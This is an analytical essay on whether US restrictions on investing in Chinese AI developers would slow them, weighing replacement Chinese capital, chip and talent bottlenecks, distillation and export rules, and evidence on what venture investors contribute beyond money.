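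The American fund industry's trade association, ICI (2023), defended the exceptions on related grounds. It told the Treasury that different kinds of investment carry different risks, and that restricting the exempt kinds would not serve the programme's goals. Its members earn fees from these funds, so it has an interest in making this argument. But forecasts for Z.ai and MiniMax suggest that replacement buyers are not hard to find. Bloomberg predicted that mainland Chinese investors would buy HK$98 billion to HK$139 billion of the two companies' shares, or roughly $12 billion to $18 billion, according to 经济参考报. JPMorgan's higher estimate of index fund buying was only $4 billion, and not all of those funds are American.

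Supporters of restrictions can reply that one fund's sale is a poor guide to what would happen if every American investor had to sell. Buyers who could easily absorb $100 million might demand a much lower price to absorb hundreds of billions. Z.ai's shares fell by as much as 10.5% in a day after it announced plans to raise another $5 billion in September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion From Private Placement* (2026). The fall may reflect limited demand, but share prices also often fall on such news because investors suspect that a company sells new shares when it thinks they are expensive.

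In *More Important than Financial Gain*, Scissors (2020) also disputes the assumption that China has plenty of its own money, arguing that Beijing had wasted a huge amount over the previous decade and was looking for foreign capital to meet its development goals. This may well be true of China as a whole but not of a handful of AI developers that Chinese investors are eager to own. The argument is more plausible for a young company without revenue or a famous name.

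His last reply is that restrictions would cost Americans so little that even a modest chance of slowing China would justify them. Chinese shares have done badly, with the Shanghai index lower in April 2024 than in January 2010. He supposes that a ban had blocked half of the increase in American holdings from 2017 to 2020 and that investors lost three percentage points of return as a result. He estimates the loss at not much more than $3 billion a year. His figures imply about $13 billion a year once all the money was invested, which is still small relative to the American economy. But the low cost supports a ban only if the ban would leave Chinese developers with less money, and for listed shares that depends on how far prices would fall once Americans had sold.

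## The view that talent, chips and published research matter more than foreign capital

Even if a ban left Chinese developers with less money, it might not slow them, because money may not be what they are short of. A developer needs computing power, skilled people and money together, and whichever runs out first limits its progress. Extra money does little for a developer that cannot get more chips. On this view, foreign investment matters little, whether active or passive, since Chinese developers get most of what they need by hiring skilled people, reading published research, renting computing power and copying others' work.

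### When more money adds nothing

Suppose a developer wants to complete as many training runs as it can in the next three months. Each run needs 100 researchers and 10,000 chips. Renting the chips costs $60 million, and wages and everything else cost another $40 million.

| Input | Needed for each run | Available | Runs this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $100 million | $500 million | 5 |
| Chips | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 |
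| Researchers | 100 | 400 | 4 |

The scarcest input sets the limit:

Number of runs = min(5, 2, 4) = 2

The developer has chips for only two runs. If a foreign investor adds $200 million, the developer can afford seven runs but still completes two, the same number it would complete if an investor withdrew $300 million. Another 10,000 chips would allow a third run without any new investor. A government that blocks foreign investment in this company will not reduce the number of runs until it has removed more than $300 million.

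Before October 2022, most Chinese start-ups could buy chips about as easily as anyone else. The United States has been tightening its controls on advanced chips for China since then, according to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The American deals that CSET counted all took place between 2015 and 2021, so today's chip shortage doesn't show that those investments did little at the time.

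People who look for a bottleneck in AI development disagree about which input is scarce. The officials who write export controls evidently think it is chips. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang think it is people, and in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) they call the contest between American and Chinese models "a proxy competition for talent". Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution drew a similar lesson from DeepSeek's success in 2025. They wrote that "human capital—not just hardware or algorithms" plays a crucial role, and that export controls and spending on computing could not fully make up for a shrinking American lead in talent. They were answering people who looked only at chips and data, so the idea that foreign investors matter little is a further inference from their work.

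### Where the researchers come from

Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those they traced, 57% took their first degree in China. Among these graduates, 69% now work in China, compared with 57% in 2022. Ma and Yang think this share rose because China's AI industry offers more jobs and American visas have become harder to get. Of all the researchers in the study, 41% now work in China and 34% in the United States, although the United States still gains more researchers from abroad than it loses. The study may miss some people who train frontier models, since their employers may not let them publish.

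Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update, published through the Hoover Institution, is narrower but closer to the frontier, covering the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, 145 (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, and a longer stay in the United States did not make a researcher more likely to remain there.

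DeepSeek started with money from a Chinese hedge fund and did not need a foreign investor to introduce it to people with foreign experience. But that experience may have mattered. Only ten of the 31 researchers who worked on all seven papers had spent their whole careers in China, a smaller share than among all the authors. The 80 authors with any American affiliation are also the most cited group, though citations may partly reflect longer careers.

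### What Chinese firms lost under sanctions

American sanctions can be used to measure how much a Chinese company benefits from contact with Americans. The US government's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. In *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025) identified 182 Chinese firms on the list that had applied for patents. They matched firms that were added to the list from 2013 onwards with unsanctioned firms in the same industry that had similar patenting trends, and compared how each group's patenting changed.

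Sanctioned firms applied for 9.9% fewer patents than they otherwise would have. The fall was 14.0% when Cao and colleagues gave more weight to frequently cited patents. Most of the decline came from firms that had previously invented things jointly with Americans, and these firms worked with Americans less after they were sanctioned. Firms that kept patenting but had never had an American co-inventor showed no significant fall.

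Cao and colleagues conclude that lost collaboration explains most of the damage. This is plausible, but firms with American co-inventors may also have used more American equipment and software, which the list cut off at the same time. Their method cannot fully separate the effect of losing collaborators from the effect of losing equipment and software.

If the study's finding is correct, it supports part of the Treasury's theory, because contact with skilled Americans helped Chinese firms invent. But those Americans were fellow inventors, and the outbound investment rules do not stop an American engineer from working on a joint patent. The study did not test whether investors provide similar help.

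The effect may also be smaller for frontier AI developers. Sanctions hurt firms less if they ranked in the top tenth of their industry by the quality and number of their past patents, and frontier developers are probably more like those firms than like the average firm. Patents are also a doubtful measure of success, since Han, Jiang and Mei, in a broader study of technological decoupling, conclude that it leads to more patents but not more profits.

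### Papers, open models and distillation

Developers can also learn from published papers and models. NeurIPS alone accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, and anyone can read them. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model acquired in training, gives away more, because others can build on the model without paying for the original training. Leading Chinese developers publish many of their weights, so their domestic rivals can start from those models. Most of the best American models are closed, and outsiders can learn from them only by asking them questions.

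Distillation uses one model's answers as training data for another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

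In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the strategy of six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said it makes developing a frontier model much faster and cheaper. The companies allegedly got access through shared subscriptions, cloud providers and resellers that hide the user's identity, none of which requires an American shareholder.

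Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the government wants support for tougher measures and the developers want credit for their own work.

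Even a developer that distils heavily still needs chips to train on the other model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). As American companies get better at blocking distillation, a developer that depends on it will have less to copy. There is some evidence of this. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

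Z.ai had raised about $4 billion in July. Four months may be too short to turn that much money into a model, but the delay is what we would expect under the bottleneck argument, since a company with plenty of money can still fall behind if it lacks something else.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese developers have been able to use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting time on them in other countries' data centres. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips, according to the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026).

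Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. The threshold is 12 million points on the government's scale of processing performance. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach it. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences for sending such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned users. The rule applies according to where a company or its parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer cannot escape it by finding American shareholders.

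Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people who spoke to Reuters. The Business Times also reports that the new restrictions could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These forecasts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's assumes a complete loss of access, whereas the rule allows for licences. Still, few estimates of a restriction's effects are this specific. A six-month delay per release is also close to what matters most here, the date at which a developer reaches a given standard.

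Because Z.ai now faces both better safeguards and tighter chip rules, its next delay will not reveal which of them mattered more.

### Can money buy what is missing?

The obvious objection to this view is that money pays for both chips and researchers, so the three are not separate inputs. Ma counts pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot among the reasons researchers stay in China, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Money may buy restricted chips too. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes a July post in which Kratsios said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used such chips in Thailand, probably for training. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Moonshot was also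 looking for more of Nvidia's advanced chips for its next, much larger model, according to Chen (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*.

The earlier example changes if an unauthorised supplier offers more chips at three times the normal rent. Each extra run then costs $220 million (3 × $60 million + $40 million). With its original $500 million, the developer can pay for two ordinary runs and one expensive one, at a total of $420 million. With the foreign investor's $200 million added, it can pay for two of each, at $640 million. The foreign money now adds a run, but that run costs more than twice the normal $100 million.

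A shortage of chips can also leave a company short of money, because it may have to turn away paying customers. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 in July because it lacked the computing power to serve them.

Defenders of the bottleneck argument can reply that money stops helping when the law limits how many chips a company can buy as well as raising their price. A company might quietly obtain a few thousand chips, but a hundred thousand are hard to hide. A foreign loan that pays for a data centre doesn't provide the licence for its chips. Pay also matters less than the objection assumes, since DeepSeek has recruited a strong team while offering lower salaries.

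The best reply from people who hold this view is that Chinese money buys chips and researchers just as well as foreign money does. But then their argument depends on the substitution rate, or how much of the lost foreign money would be replaced. If other investors would not replace it, and money can still buy some chips, losing a foreign investor slows the developer down.

Developers can also substitute one input for another, whereas the example assumed they need inputs in fixed proportions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models although the company had comparatively little computing power, according to Yu (2026) in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*. Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), match models about three or four times that size. If skilled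 engineers can make up for missing chips to this extent, talent matters more, and money helps only as far as it attracts those engineers.

Outside China, the main constraint may be different. A French developer can buy Nvidia's chips without an American licence, so a lack of money is more likely to hold it back, and foreign capital may help it more than it would help a Chinese rival. Gulf developers are closer to the Chinese position because they have rich backers at home but need American permission to get the chips.

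## Whether venture investors add anything besides money

If Chinese investors replaced every dollar that Americans withdrew, a Chinese developer would lose only what the Americans had brought besides money. Economists have tried for decades to measure that contribution, mostly by studying American venture firms and the American start-ups they back.

Some founders clearly value investors' advice. Microsoft made money from the start and didn't need outside finance, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. Bill Gates and Paul Allen still sold 5% of the company to a venture capitalist for $1 million, because they wanted an experienced adviser on the board. Gates later said that they never touched the money, while the investor stayed on the board for decades. But Microsoft might have done just as well without the advice. To find out whether such help matters, researchers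 have to compare otherwise similar companies with and without it.

### When visits became easier

The airline study by Bernstein and colleagues comes close to such a comparison. It covers 22,986 American start-ups and their 3,158 lead investors between 1977 and 2006. New air routes shortened the trip between investor and company for 1,131 pairs, by an average of 126 minutes per round trip. As with Anesta, the investors had already chosen their companies, so selection cannot explain any improvement.

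The companies applied for 3.1% more patents, citations per patent rose by 5.8%, and the chance of a stock market listing in any given year rose by 1.0 percentage point. Most of the improvement came one to two years after the route opened, and patents and citations did not rise significantly in the year before. The results also held for routes that came with a new airline hub or a merger between airlines, which a venture firm was unlikely to have arranged. This makes it less likely that the results came from investors lobbying airlines for better connections to companies that were already thriving.

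The 3.1% increase is small in absolute terms, at about 0.04 of a patent a year per company, or one extra patent a year for every 25 companies. The companies that gained a route averaged only 0.28 patents a year. Because many had none, Bernstein and colleagues added one to each company's count before calculating percentage changes, so the 3.1% applies to an average of about 1.28.

On the other hand, the study measures the effect of slightly more contact. Overall passenger traffic between cities that gained a route rose by about 15%. If venture investors responded similarly, a company that used to get ten visits a year would have got one or two more. The 3.1% is therefore a poor guide to how the company would have fared with no visits.

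According to the Treasury's theory, a passive investor in the same company should make less difference. Bernstein and colleagues tested this by repeating their analysis for routes between companies and their other venture investors. (An older survey that they cite found that a venture capitalist spends ten times as many hours on a company when acting as lead.)

| Change after a new route | Route to the lead investor | Route to another investor |
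|---|---|---|
| Patents | +3.1% | −1.3% |
| Citations per patent | +5.8% | −2.1% |
| Yearly chance of a listing | +1.0 point | +0.8 point |
| Yearly chance of a listing or a sale for over $25 million | +1.4 points | +1.4 points |

All the results for lead investors are statistically significant, and none of the results for other investors are. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that easier travel matters mainly for active investors. The table supports this conclusion for patents and citations. But for listings and sales, the estimates for the two groups are nearly the same, and those for other investors are just less precise. Visits from a passive investor may help a company go public as much as visits from a lead investor do.

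The 2024 rule covers both kinds of investor, although on this evidence only the lead does much for a company's inventions.

The study cannot completely separate advice from money either. New air routes also increased total venture investment between the cities they connected by 4.6%. An investor who visits more often may become more confident and put more into the next round, and the company could spend that money on research.

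Bernstein and colleagues had no record of the visits. They surveyed 306 venture investors about how a direct flight would affect them, and 83% agreed that they would visit more often. This evidence is indirect, and it comes from a survey of alumni of the researchers' own universities, only 14.5% of whom replied. Fu (2024), in *How Does Active Involvement Benefit Investors?*, measured visits more directly with location data from mobile phones. Fu assumed that a phone belonged to a venture firm's employee if it was regularly near the firm's office on working days. Fu then counted a visit whenever that phone stayed within 200 metres of a company the firm had backed for at least half an hour.

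Fu's data cover more than 150,000 investments between 2018 and early 2023. Investors visited struggling companies more often, so a simple comparison would make visits look harmful. Fu therefore compared months when travel between the investor's and the company's offices was easier with months when it was harder, measuring ease by how many unrelated people passed near both. More visits made a company more likely to reach a valuation of $1 billion.

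Fu also found that corporate investors, private equity firms and hedge funds visited companies about as often as venture firms did, so an investor's type is a weak guide to how active it is. Investors who visited more got better reviews from founders and attracted more start-ups looking for money. An investor with a small stake may therefore help a company for the sake of its own reputation, even if its share of the profit would not justify the time.

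### How much is good choosing?

Companies with more experienced venture investors are more likely to list on a stock market. Even if these investors help, they may owe most of their success to choosing good companies. Sørensen (2007), in *How Smart Is Smart Money?*, estimated the effects of help and selection together.

Sørensen used differences in the other investors and companies in each market to separate the effect of investors' help from the effect of their choice of companies. Suppose a venture firm is the most experienced in one market but only the fifth most experienced in another. Its advice is equally good in both, but it can probably choose first in the first market and must take weaker companies in the second. Comparing how its companies fare in the two markets helps show how much of their success depends on the firm's choice. The result relies on a mathematical model of how investors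 and companies pair up, so it could be wrong if the model is wrong.

Using American data from 1975 to 1995, Sørensen estimated that investors' choice of companies mattered almost twice as much as their help in explaining why companies with more experienced investors were more likely to go public. For example, if these companies were 12 percentage points more likely to go public (an invented figure), about 8 points would come from choice and 4 from help. The study compared more experienced investors with less experienced ones, so the gain from having any venture investor at all could be larger or smaller.

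Venture investors tend to think they add more value by choosing companies than by helping them afterwards. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 49% of firms ranked selection as the most important way they create value, while 27% ranked the help they give after investing. Asked what had made their investments succeed or fail, investors most often named the company's team and did not mention their own contribution. These answers are informative because investors have an incentive to exaggerate their usefulness.

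That matters for policy, because a ban can take away only the help, which on these estimates is the smaller part.

### Managers, staff and the next round of funding

Venture investors may help a young company acquire ordinary business skills. In *Venture Capital and the Professionalization of Start‐Up Firms*, Hellmann and Puri (2002) found that venture-backed start-ups in Silicon Valley were more likely to adopt formal personnel policies, give employees stock options and hire a marketing chief. These start-ups were also more likely to replace the founder with an outside chief executive, and did so sooner, sometimes against the founder's wishes.

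Some of this apparent managerial help may be selection, because a founder who plans to build a large company quickly is more likely both to seek venture money and to hire a marketing chief.

Ewens and Sosyura (2023), in *Irreplaceable Venture Capitalists*, used a stricter test. They collected data on the boards of more than 18,000 start-ups and looked at what happened when a venture investor on the board died. They compared those companies with others backed by the same venture firm, which removes most of the effect of how the firm chooses companies. They excluded suicides because a director might have despaired over the company's prospects.

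Losing the director raised the company's risk of failure over the next three years by 6.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 31%. It also lowered the chance of a successful listing or sale by 9.6 points. Companies that did list or find a buyer took 18 months longer to do so.

The clearest damage was to fundraising. A company that had lost a director was 17% less likely to raise another round, and if it did, the round took four months longer and attracted fewer new investors. Some companies turned to lenders or to investors outside venture capital, but their capital still grew 22% more slowly. Gompers and colleagues' survey fits this result, especially for young companies. Introductions to other investors were more common among venture firms that specialise in early-stage investments (81%) than among late-stage specialists (58%).

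Ewens and Sosyura found no significant effect of a director's death on the number of employees, new products or chief executive turnover. Investors may still contribute to these, because the study measures only what the dead director's replacement, usually from the same venture firm, could not supply. Another partner can apparently recruit staff and supervise managers just as well, but cannot quickly rebuild the dead director's relationships with other investors.

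A ban on foreign investment would remove the whole venture firm, so the company could lose more than these companies did. The loss would depend largely on whether a domestic firm with equally good contacts replaced the foreign one.

The best-documented way investors help is therefore by helping companies raise more money. This could matter a great deal to a young, little-known AI developer, because waiting four more months for money to rent computing power could delay its next model by about as long. A developer as well funded as Z.ai would hardly notice losing an investor's introductions.

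The airline study does not establish how investors helped. In MIT News' *Do venture capitalists matter?*, Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, a Harvard economist who did not take part in the study, suggested that an attentive investor may be more willing to let a company experiment, or may push it to meet its targets. Freedom to experiment would be valuable to an AI developer, which has to run many experiments. An investor could provide it without knowing anything about machine learning, by tolerating expensive failures.

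Some investors hinder the companies they fund. *Venture Capital Contract Design and Innovation* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines 741 contracts that American start-ups signed with venture investors between 2002 and 2016. Companies produced fewer patents when the contract gave investors strong protection against losses, such as the right to take their money out first and then share in what was left. The difference was greatest in the second year and had shrunk by the third. Weaker companies may have had to accept harsher terms, which would explain part of the difference.

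### Technical knowledge

There is much less evidence that venture investors bring technical knowledge. The survey by Gompers and colleagues gave investors a list of activities that covered strategy, operations, hiring and introductions. Technical advice wasn't on the list, and it came up only in answers from the one in five investors who added activities of their own. Investors may give it more often than those answers suggest, because people often don't think to mention what a survey leaves out.

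Bernstein and colleagues checked whether easier travel gave companies more access to knowledge in the investor's city, for instance at its universities and trade shows. If it had, patents from that city should have made up a larger share of the citations in the companies' new patents, but that share did not rise. Companies also gained nothing from new routes to randomly chosen venture firms in San Francisco, San Jose, Boston or New York, so a quicker trip to a technology centre did not help by itself. These results make it less likely that companies learned about local inventions through their investors, though investors could still have passed on unpatented ideas.

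A venture firm can also introduce the companies in its portfolio to each other. González-Uribe (2020), as summarised in Leccese's *Strategic Investment in Competitors* (2025), studied how such companies share resources for innovation. When a company joined a venture firm's portfolio, several measures of its exchanges with the firm's other companies rose by 60% on average, compared with similar companies outside the portfolio. These exchanges are closer to technical knowledge than anything the other studies found, but the knowledge comes from the other companies, and the investor who introduces them does not need to understand it.

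A 60% rise can still be small in absolute terms. If 5 in 100 companies would otherwise have had such an exchange in a given year, the rise would bring the number to 8. Comparing similar companies removes only the differences that researchers can observe. The venture firm may have chosen a company because its technology already suited the firm's other companies, in which case some of them would have worked together anyway.

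Companies in the same portfolio have less reason to share when they compete, and their investor may favor one over another. Leccese studied technology start-ups between 2008 and 2021, sorting them into about 200 narrow lines of business to find rivals with the same investor. When an investor funded two rivals in different years, the one it funded later raised at least 48% more venture money than start-ups that shared no investor with a rival. The one it funded first usually did worse than those start-ups. When the investor backed both in the same year, both gained.

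Part of this is selection, because an investor chooses better in a field it already knows. Leccese argues that the investor also directs help and information towards the more promising company. Founders have worried about their information being used this way. Alarm.com, for example, sued one of its investors, ABS Capital Partners, for "misuse of confidential information" after ABS backed a direct competitor.

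An investor with stakes in several AI developers would face the same temptation, despite its duty of confidence. But Leccese's results are about funding, and better funding does not show that anyone shared secrets.

### Applying the results to AI developers

The companies in these studies were much smaller than a frontier AI developer. In the airline study, start-ups that gained an air route received an average of $1.7 million a year from venture investors. MiniMax spent more than 180 times as much in the first nine months of 2025. About 39% of the start-ups in the airline study were in software or internet businesses, so differences in industry are less of a problem than differences in size when applying the results to frontier developers.

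Investors' help seems to matter most when a company is young. The effect of a new air route on patents was about 4.5 times as large for early-stage companies as for later ones. By the time a developer can afford to train a large model, it may already have received most of the help a venture investor can give. Blocking a foreign investor from a late funding round would then mainly deprive the developer of money. A small early investment in a ten-person laboratory could bring more help, even though it looks trivial in financial statistics.

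Much of the evidence is also old. The airline study ends in 2006, and since then some venture firms have adopted what Ewens and Sosyura call a "spray and pray" approach, backing more start-ups and giving each less support. Better communication technology has probably made flights less important too. When Bernstein and colleagues asked investors about the benefits of a direct flight, investors were least likely to agree that it would help them communicate. Fu's results suggest that visits still helped companies in recent years, but by raising their valuations.

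A high valuation is a doubtful sign of capability in AI, because investors may value a developer at billions before it has released a competitive model. Listings and further funding have the same weakness, and patents don't cover most of what an AI developer knows. None of these studies tested the quality of a company's technology directly, as one can with an AI model. The delays that Ewens and Sosyura found are more useful, since they can at least be compared with the time between successive models.

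Distance may limit how much investors can help companies abroad. In the airline study, cutting a round trip within the United States by about two hours was enough to affect a company's results, and Fu found that investors visit nearby companies more often. A partner in California who backs a start-up in Hangzhou faces a much longer journey and may not speak the founders' language or know their customers, though colleagues living in China could make up for this.

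## Whether foreign venture investors help companies in another country

Distance can also help an investor. A partner in California may know little about a Hangzhou start-up's customers, but is much closer than the founders to the banks and law firms that arrange American stock market listings. In *Foreign venture capitalists and the internationalization of entrepreneurial companies*, Humphery-Jenner and Suchard (2013) found that venture-backed companies in China with a foreign venture investor were more likely to list on a foreign exchange, and to use a top lawyer, banker or accountant when they did.

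Foreign funds often prepared companies for an overseas listing from the start. Guo and Jiang report in *Venture Capital Investment and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Firms* that a foreign fund, once it decided to invest, typically helped the founders register a holding company overseas, which then took control of the Chinese business. The deal could then follow foreign law, so the investors could use convertible securities and preferred shares, which China did not recognise until 2005. The overseas parent presumably also made a foreign listing easier. Some of the effect is probably selection, since founders who wanted a foreign listing had good reason to look for a foreign investor.

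Chinese investors with experience of American listings helped too. *Venture Capitalists' Experience and Foreign IPOs* covers venture-backed Chinese companies that listed in China or the United States between 2002 and 2012. Chinese venture firms' experience of American listings made the companies they backed more likely to list in the United States, but their experience of Chinese listings did not.

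These results are about access to finance. An AI developer can use the money it raises in a stock market listing to buy computing power, but working with a good banker does not help it train a better model.

### Local staff and local partners

Many foreign venture firms dealt with the distance by opening offices in China. By the end of 2012, 71% of those with at least four Chinese deals had one, according to *Responding to uncertainty* (Huang, Kenney and Patton, 2015). The person who visited a start-up for an American firm may therefore often have lived in China.

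In *The impact of hiring local managers on foreign venture capital performance*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2022) followed 1,939 Chinese companies that received first-round investments from 282 foreign lead investors between 2000 and 2015, tracking the outcomes until the end of 2018. Surprisingly, foreign investors did better the more their home country's culture differed from China's. Hiring local managers strengthened this advantage, especially if the managers had political connections. Local managers also made more difference in industries that the government supported and in provinces where it intervened heavily.

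The pattern suggests that local managers contributed relationships more than technology. A well-connected manager might help a start-up get a licence or meet an official. The foreign firm gained these relationships by hiring someone who already had them. If the firm left China, that person could stay and do the same job for a Chinese fund.

A foreign firm can also invest alongside a local partner. Huang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which mixed groups of foreign and domestic investors performed better than all-foreign or all-domestic groups, as we would expect if each side supplies something the other lacks. But their own results suggest that mixed groups may do well partly because they back companies that have already survived their riskiest years. In China, foreign investors were most likely to bring in Chinese partners in later rounds and at more mature companies, and least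 likely to do so at the seed stage, when a company is just starting.

Zhang, Zhang and Schwab (2024) found initial evidence that Western venture firms entering China between 1997 and 2008 learned to work with local firms through partners from "bridge economies".

### Foreign and domestic funds compared

Guo and Jiang come closest to testing whether foreign investors help a company more than domestic ones. They matched 258 venture-backed Chinese manufacturers with companies that had no venture investor but were in the same industry and province and had been similarly profitable. They measured how the gap between the two groups changed after the investment, depending on whether the lead investor was headquartered in China or abroad.

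| Change relative to companies without venture investors | Foreign lead investor | Chinese lead investor |
|---|---|---|
| Return on sales and on equity | Rose | No significant change |
| Net profit per employee | Rose | Rose |
| Research spending as a share of sales | Rose | No significant change |
| Sales growth | No significant change | Fell |

Companies with Chinese or foreign investors were already ahead on all these measures. Guo and Jiang conclude that Chinese investors mostly chose good companies, while foreign investors also improved them. The table is a little less decisive than their conclusion, because a statistically significant result and an insignificant one can still be close in size.

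Research spending is the only one of these measures that is much use for judging technology, and the evidence on it is thin. The survey that supplied the data recorded research spending only from 2005 to 2007, so it has no pre-investment figures for companies that first received venture money before 2005. The venture-backed companies spent an average of just 1% of their sales on research, whereas the AI developer Z.ai spent nearly seven times its revenue on research computing alone in the first half of 2025. The survey also left out software and internet companies, which resemble AI developers more than manufacturers do.

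It is also unclear how much the investors' nationality mattered. Most of the Chinese venture firms were offshoots of local governments, large corporations or universities. Former officials and managers of state companies ran many of them for a fixed salary plus a bonus. Partners in foreign funds typically kept 15% to 20% of the profits, so they had much more reason to help a company succeed. China did not allow limited partnerships, the usual legal form for venture funds, until June 2007. Foreign firms managed an average of $255 million in 2006, compared with $37 million for Chinese firms, so they may simply have given companies more money.

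A Chinese partner with the same experience and the same share of the profits might therefore have helped just as much. Few such people worked for Chinese funds in 2005, but more did as China's venture industry grew.

### How China acquired a venture industry

China's government began setting up venture programmes in the mid-1980s, and for about ten years central and local governments were the main participants. Companies and private individuals could not invest in venture funds until 1996, and foreign funds had no clear legal status until 2001. Further reforms followed, and venture funds raised over $4 billion for China in 2005, up from $699 million in 2004. By Guo and Jiang's count, foreign firms made more than 65% of venture investments by value between 2001 and 2008.

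Foreign firms also brought experience of venture investing. Malkin (2021), in *China's Experience in Building a Venture Capital Sector*, credits IDG, which had an American parent, with laying the foundations of China's venture industry in the early 1990s. Other foreign funds typically arrived with Chinese professionals who had studied or worked abroad. The Chinese government had encouraged students to go abroad since 1978, and from the 1990s it used tax breaks, grants and loans to attract them back.

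In *Appropriate Entrepreneurship?*, Lerner, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the backgrounds of the five venture groups that made the most deals in China and Hong Kong between 2001 and 2019.

| Venture group | American parent or co-manager | Founder who had worked in American venture capital | Number of deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDG Capital | Yes | No | 897 |
| Sequoia Capital China | Yes | Yes | 761 |
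| Matrix Partners China | Yes | No | 606 |
| Qiming Venture Partners | No | Yes | 578 |
| ZhenFund | Yes | No | 526 |

All five had a founder who had studied and worked in the United States, but only two had a founder with experience in venture capital there. The others must have learned the business another way, perhaps from their American parent or co-manager, or by doing it. Sebastian Mallaby, a historian of venture capital whom Lerner and colleagues quote, writes that Chinese venture investors "carefully absorbed the US venture playbook".

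Domestic venture firms can also learn by investing alongside foreign ones. *Do venture capital firms benefit from international syndicates?* (Khurshed, Mohamed and Schwienbacher, 2020) studied 3,309 companies in 13 Asian countries, including China, that had at least one domestic venture investor and received their first venture money between 1996 and 2009. Domestic firms that had already invested alongside a foreign firm were more likely to back early-stage and high-technology companies, and more of their companies went public or were acquired. This improvement was greater if the earlier partner was North American or European than if it was from elsewhere in Asia.

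All the domestic firms in the study had invested alongside other domestic firms before, so experience with shared deals alone does not explain the difference. But foreign firms may have picked the most capable local partners, in which case the results would overstate how much those partners learned from them. Chinese firms also had fewer chances to learn about seed investing, since foreign investors were least likely to include them at that stage.

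If foreign firms did teach Chinese ones, the Treasury's theory was probably truer in 2005 than it is now. American venture firms could then offer skills that start-ups had trouble finding in China. Today a start-up may be able to get similar help from someone who learned the business at an American firm's Chinese office. According to Lerner and colleagues, private venture firms supplied 71% of the money raised by venture-backed Chinese companies between 2010 and 2023, and government funds supplied 19%. An American ban can stop new investments, but Chinese fund managers will keep the skills they learned from earlier ones.

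### From China to other emerging economies

China's share of global venture investment rose from 0.3% in 2001 to an average of 22% between 2014 and 2021. Lerner and colleagues used this boom to study how entrepreneurship spreads between countries. They sorted 88,267 companies in 152 countries into 263 narrow sectors and identified the sectors in which China was strong relative to the United States. They then measured how closely each country resembled China in ways relevant to each sector. For education technology, for example, they compared literacy and the number of pupils per teacher.

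To illustrate their method, suppose China leads in education technology but not in some other sector. After its boom, a country with similar schools gains 30 education technology deals a year and 10 deals in the other sector. A country with very different schools gains 15 and 10. The estimated effect of China's boom is then:

(30 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 15 deals a year

The calculation removes growth that the whole country or sector would have had anyway. Lerner and colleagues also found similar results when they used only the differences between sectors that came from Chinese policy. For example, China restricted private access to weather data, which held back its climate data companies for reasons unrelated to such companies' prospects in Brazil or Kenya.

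China's venture boom increased venture activity in other emerging economies by an estimated 42%. Most of the extra investment came from local investors. The effects on Chinese and American investment were about a quarter as large and not statistically significant, and only 2.5% of deals in these countries included a Chinese investor.

Entrepreneurs were apparently copying Chinese companies, since new companies' descriptions of their business became more like those of Chinese companies founded in the previous five years. For example, Pinduoduo, a Chinese shopping company, lets customers get lower prices by buying as a group. An Indonesian start-up called Super adapted the idea and described itself as "Pinduoduo for Indonesia".

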